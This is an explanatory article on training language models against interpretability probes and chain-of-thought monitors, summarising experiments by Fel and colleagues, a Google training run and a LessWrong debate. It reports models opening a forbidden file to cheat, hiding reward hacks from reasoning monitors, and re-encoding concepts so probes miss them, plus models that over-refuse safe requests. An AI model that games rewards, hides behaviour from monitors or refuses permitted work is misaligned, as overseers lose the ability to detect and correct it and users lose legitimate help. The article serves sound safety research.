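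The concept can also disappear from the layer, depending on the formula for the reliance penalty. If the layers above consist of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, the Gradient penalty sends no gradient to the layers below, so it does not train them to change what they represent. Gradient × Input sends a gradient to those layers because it also depends on how much of the background is present. In DINOv2, the average activations for land and water backgrounds stayed apart under Gradient, but merged within each class of bird under Gradient × Input when the direction was recomputed regularly.

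In the third outcome, the concept disappears from the averages that a linear probe relies on but remains in higher-order statistics, such as the spread of the activations. For example, let c be a wanted feature and q an unwanted one, each equal to 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. One neuron computes ReLU(q + c) and the other ReLU(q − c).

| c | q | First neuron | Second neuron | Sum | Difference |
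|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum reveals q, so an engineer projects it out, which leaves only the difference. The difference averages zero for both values of q, so a linear probe fitted by least squares can't detect q. But the difference still determines q, since it is 2 or −2 when q is 1 and 0 when q is −1. Algebraically, the difference is c + cq, so q remains in the product cq. The next layer can compute ReLU(d) + ReLU(−d), where d is the difference. The result is 2 when q is 1 and 0 when q is −1, so a linear probe can read q again there.

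Fel and colleagues found such a product code in a small residual network immediately after the first projection, before any further training. Whether training then used it depended on how often they recomputed the projection. When they recomputed the direction every 20 steps or less often, the network rebuilt a linear representation, and a linear probe explained at least 90% of the variation in the unwanted feature. When they recomputed it every 10 steps or more often, a linear probe explained at most 1.4%, while a small nonlinear probe explained 99%. Accuracy stayed at 80% even after a fresh projection. The network could reach about 81% with both features and about 65% without the unwanted one, so it was still using the unwanted feature. The threshold evidently varies, because recomputing every 20 steps was enough to produce a nonlinear code in the version described earlier.

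A probe can also detect a concept that the network cannot use. In the version with a linear head, repeated projection reduced accuracy to chance. A nonlinear probe could still read the unwanted feature well, but the head could not decode the product.

### Five levels of monitoring

Whether a concept is still "monitorable" depends on the monitor. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels of monitorability, based on how much of the original monitor a developer may replace.

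| Level | Monitor | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe | A concept that the original direction still detects |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | A concept that has moved to another direction |
| 3 | A nonlinear probe at the same layer | A product code |
| 4 | A probe at another layer | A concept that another layer still represents, or that a later layer has decoded |
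| 5 | A different model that reads the input or output | Signs of the concept in the text or image |

Success at level 5 establishes nothing about the trained model's own activations. The five levels also don't cover every place to look. A network could combine the concept with several other features, or spread it over many tokens or layers, and each case would probably need its own kind of monitor.

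The bird experiment shows why one level isn't enough. Fel and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random example with the concept above one without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). At the ninth block of DINOv2, they applied LEACE, a method that equalises the average activations of two groups so that no linear probe can tell them apart. The original direction then scored 0.44 and a new linear probe 0.59, both close to chance. But a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers.

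Reliance penalties at the same block left the original direction with an AUROC of 0.98 or better. At the last layer, the Gradient penalty also kept it close to 1, but the penalties that gave the most accurate classifiers, including Gradient × Input, brought both the original direction and a new nonlinear probe close to chance. A developer may therefore have to choose between slightly better behaviour and being able to read the concept after training. The choice was easier for sycophancy, because training with Gradient × Input lowered the original direction's AUROC only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a new linear probe was still perfect.

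### A forbidden file

Fel and colleagues compared the three kinds of reader in reinforcement learning by giving Qwen3.5-9B an arithmetic game. The model reads numbers from one file and combines them to reach a target. The prompt gives a range that contains the target. A second file contains the target itself, but the prompt forbids the model from opening it. A correct answer on the first attempt earns a reward of 1, and further attempts lower the reward slightly.

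The researchers scored each response by the highest value a linear probe gave to any of its tokens, then compared that score with those of the other responses in a group of 32. A response that scored one standard deviation above the group's average lost up to 0.4 points of reward.

Without the penalty, the share of responses that opened the forbidden file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and the model stopped solving problems honestly. Penalising a random direction made no difference. Discarding the responses that opened the file worked in only one of three runs. All the probe-based penalties nearly eliminated the cheating, and by the end the model solved 96% to 98% of problems without the file. The researchers measured cheating by counting how often the model opened the file, so the drop was not due to the probes failing to detect it.

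They then tested the original probe on the trained model's activations as it read the starting model's responses. When gradients had passed through the score during training, the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on cheating and on permitted actions) fell from 0.98 to 0.57, close to the chance level of 0.5. With the other methods, it was between 0.87 and 0.90. A new linear probe reached 0.97 or 0.98 in every case. The model trained with gradients passing through the score cheated as rarely as the others, so this difference could not have been detected from behaviour alone.

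The game was a favourable test because the model could earn the full reward without cheating. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so once a model learned this, it could ignore the file and had no more incentive to cheat. The effect still carried over to chess puzzles that came with a forbidden file containing the best move. The starting model opened that file in 30% of episodes and solved 26% honestly. Ordinary training on the number game raised the rate of opening the file to 99%, while every probe-based penalty reduced it to 0.4% or less. Honest solutions rose to between 48% and 60% when the score came from the model's own activations, and to 71% when it came from a frozen reader. Some of this gain comes from opening the file less often.

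### Harmful answers

In the second comparison, Fel and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct without its usual tendency to refuse. The attached method, from Libon and colleagues, adds a loss of max(0, 1 + z) for each token, where z is the probe's harmfulness score, so the loss reaches zero only when the score falls to −1. The gradient passes through the model's activations, and the researchers refit the probe after every update. Fel and colleagues compared this method with a reward based on a difference-of-means direction in a frozen copy of the starting model.

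| | Mistral: harmfulness | Mistral: original probe | Mistral: safe requests answered | Llama: harmfulness | Llama: original probe | Llama: safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 0.71 | 0.87 | 98% |
| Gradient through the probe | 0.16 | 0.64 | 98% | 0.19 | 0.52 | 90% |
| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 0.84 | 80% | 0.01 | 0.85 | 86% |

*Harmfulness runs from 0 to 1. The probe columns give the AUROC of the probe from before training.*

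The frozen reader reduced harmful answers further and kept the original probe working, but the models refused more safe requests. The two methods differ in the path of the gradient, but also in that one uses a trained probe and the other a difference of means. The researchers separated these two factors in further runs. When they used a trained probe's score only as a reward, the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. When they started from a loss based on the frozen copy and added a penalty whose gradient passed through the original probe, its AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama. This is good evidence that the gradient through the score lowered the probe's AUROC, although the researchers ran each setting only once.

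The models trained through the probe still contained information about harm. After 50 updates, a new linear probe scored between 0.84 and 0.86. After 400 updates, Mistral's original probe scored 0.30, which means it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones, while new linear probes scored at least 0.83. Nonlinear probes scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than linear ones, about the same gain as in a model trained without a harm penalty, so there was little sign of a product code.

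A concept's direction can rotate during training while the original probe still works, so measuring the rotation can't replace testing the probe. With the frozen reader, the difference of means in Mistral turned by about 50°, yet the original probe still scored 0.84. To see how this can happen, suppose a harmful answer shifts the activation by (1, 0) before training and by (1, 1.2) after. The direction has turned by about 50°, but a probe that reads only the first coordinate still detects a shift of 1.

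Longer training exposed weaknesses in both methods. To limit distortion, the attached method ignores tokens whose activations are more than twice their usual length. Training through the probe gradually lengthened the activations until tokens passed this limit and stopped counting toward the loss, so a low loss no longer meant that the probe detected little harm. With the frozen reader, Llama's activations stayed close to their original length, but its answers eventually became long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which score low for harm but are unhelpful.

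### Google's accidental penalty

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor that text much as they monitor activations. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

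During the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but the model kept hacking. Characteristics associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause.

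If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen fewer hacks even though the total had risen.

Detaching or freezing the reader would not have prevented this. The model writes the reasoning, so training could lower the penalty through the first term of the gradient alone, by making the model write different reasoning and then take the same shortcut. In the number game, the researchers could check whether the model had opened the file, but a developer who relies on the reasoning to discover the behaviour has no such check. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

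Written reasoning may become less informative even without a penalty. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied two indirect measures of this: how well a model performs without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Better base models tend to score higher on the first, and reinforcement learning can raise the second. The researchers expect both trends to make reasoning harder to monitor as models become more capable. If they are right, developers will depend more on probes, and a training method that ruins a probe will do more harm.

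### Should anyone train with interpretability tools?

In February 2026, after McGrath's essay on intentional design, critics on LessWrong objected that optimising against an interpretability tool eventually ruins the tool. They called it "the most forbidden technique", the title of a 2025 post by Zvi Mowshowitz. They feared that if a developer detected bad thoughts in a model's reasoning or activations and penalised them, the model would learn to have the same thoughts in a form that the detector misses. Google's run closely fits this description, as does the damage to the original probes when gradients passed through them.

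McGrath had anticipated this objection in Goodfire's essay. He agrees that a naive penalty teaches a model to fool the probe, but says that fairly simple changes, such as running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, have held up under substantial training. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed keeping interpretability as a test of finished models, and a test loses its value if developers also train on it. To address this, McGrath suggests using one set of interpretability techniques for training and another for testing.

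Someone on LessWrong replied that Goodfire's plan to choose among labelled gradient components would help only if people could correctly interpret every component, because otherwise the pressure would move into whatever nobody had understood. One commenter doubted that the damage is inevitable, citing human compassion. The commenter argued that people feel rewarded when they believe a distant friend is happy, so the brain seems to connect a reward to an internal belief, yet compassion doesn't wear away with age.

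The harmfulness runs give some support to both sides. Testing with a different tool works if the tools are different enough. When gradients passed through a probe at layer 19, the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward, so a second probe prepared in advance for another of those layers would not have been an independent check. A probe refitted after training did work. But refitting requires labelled examples, and the researchers already had a large collection of answers marked as harmful or safe. The critics' reply is strongest for concepts that nobody has thought to label, because there are no examples to refit a probe on.

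This reply is weaker when training doesn't push the model to change how it represents the feature. In the number game, the model could earn full reward honestly, and the original probe stayed fairly accurate unless the gradient passed through it. The reply applies more strongly to tasks where the unwanted behaviour always earns extra reward.

Leaving a test out of the loss is also not enough to keep it separate from training. If a developer adjusts the reward or the training settings every time a monitor finds a problem, and keeps the version that passes, the monitor has influenced training without any gradient. Fel and colleagues point out that ordinary post-training already creates this indirect pressure. They conclude that developers should measure the effects of training with internal features rather than rule out such training, although they have not shown that their favourable results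 extend to frontier models.

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026) says he does not know whether using model internals to train frontier models would do more good than harm, but he thinks it would be a mistake not to do the research needed to find out. He notes that safety researchers, including himself, had worked on such methods before Goodfire attracted criticism for it.
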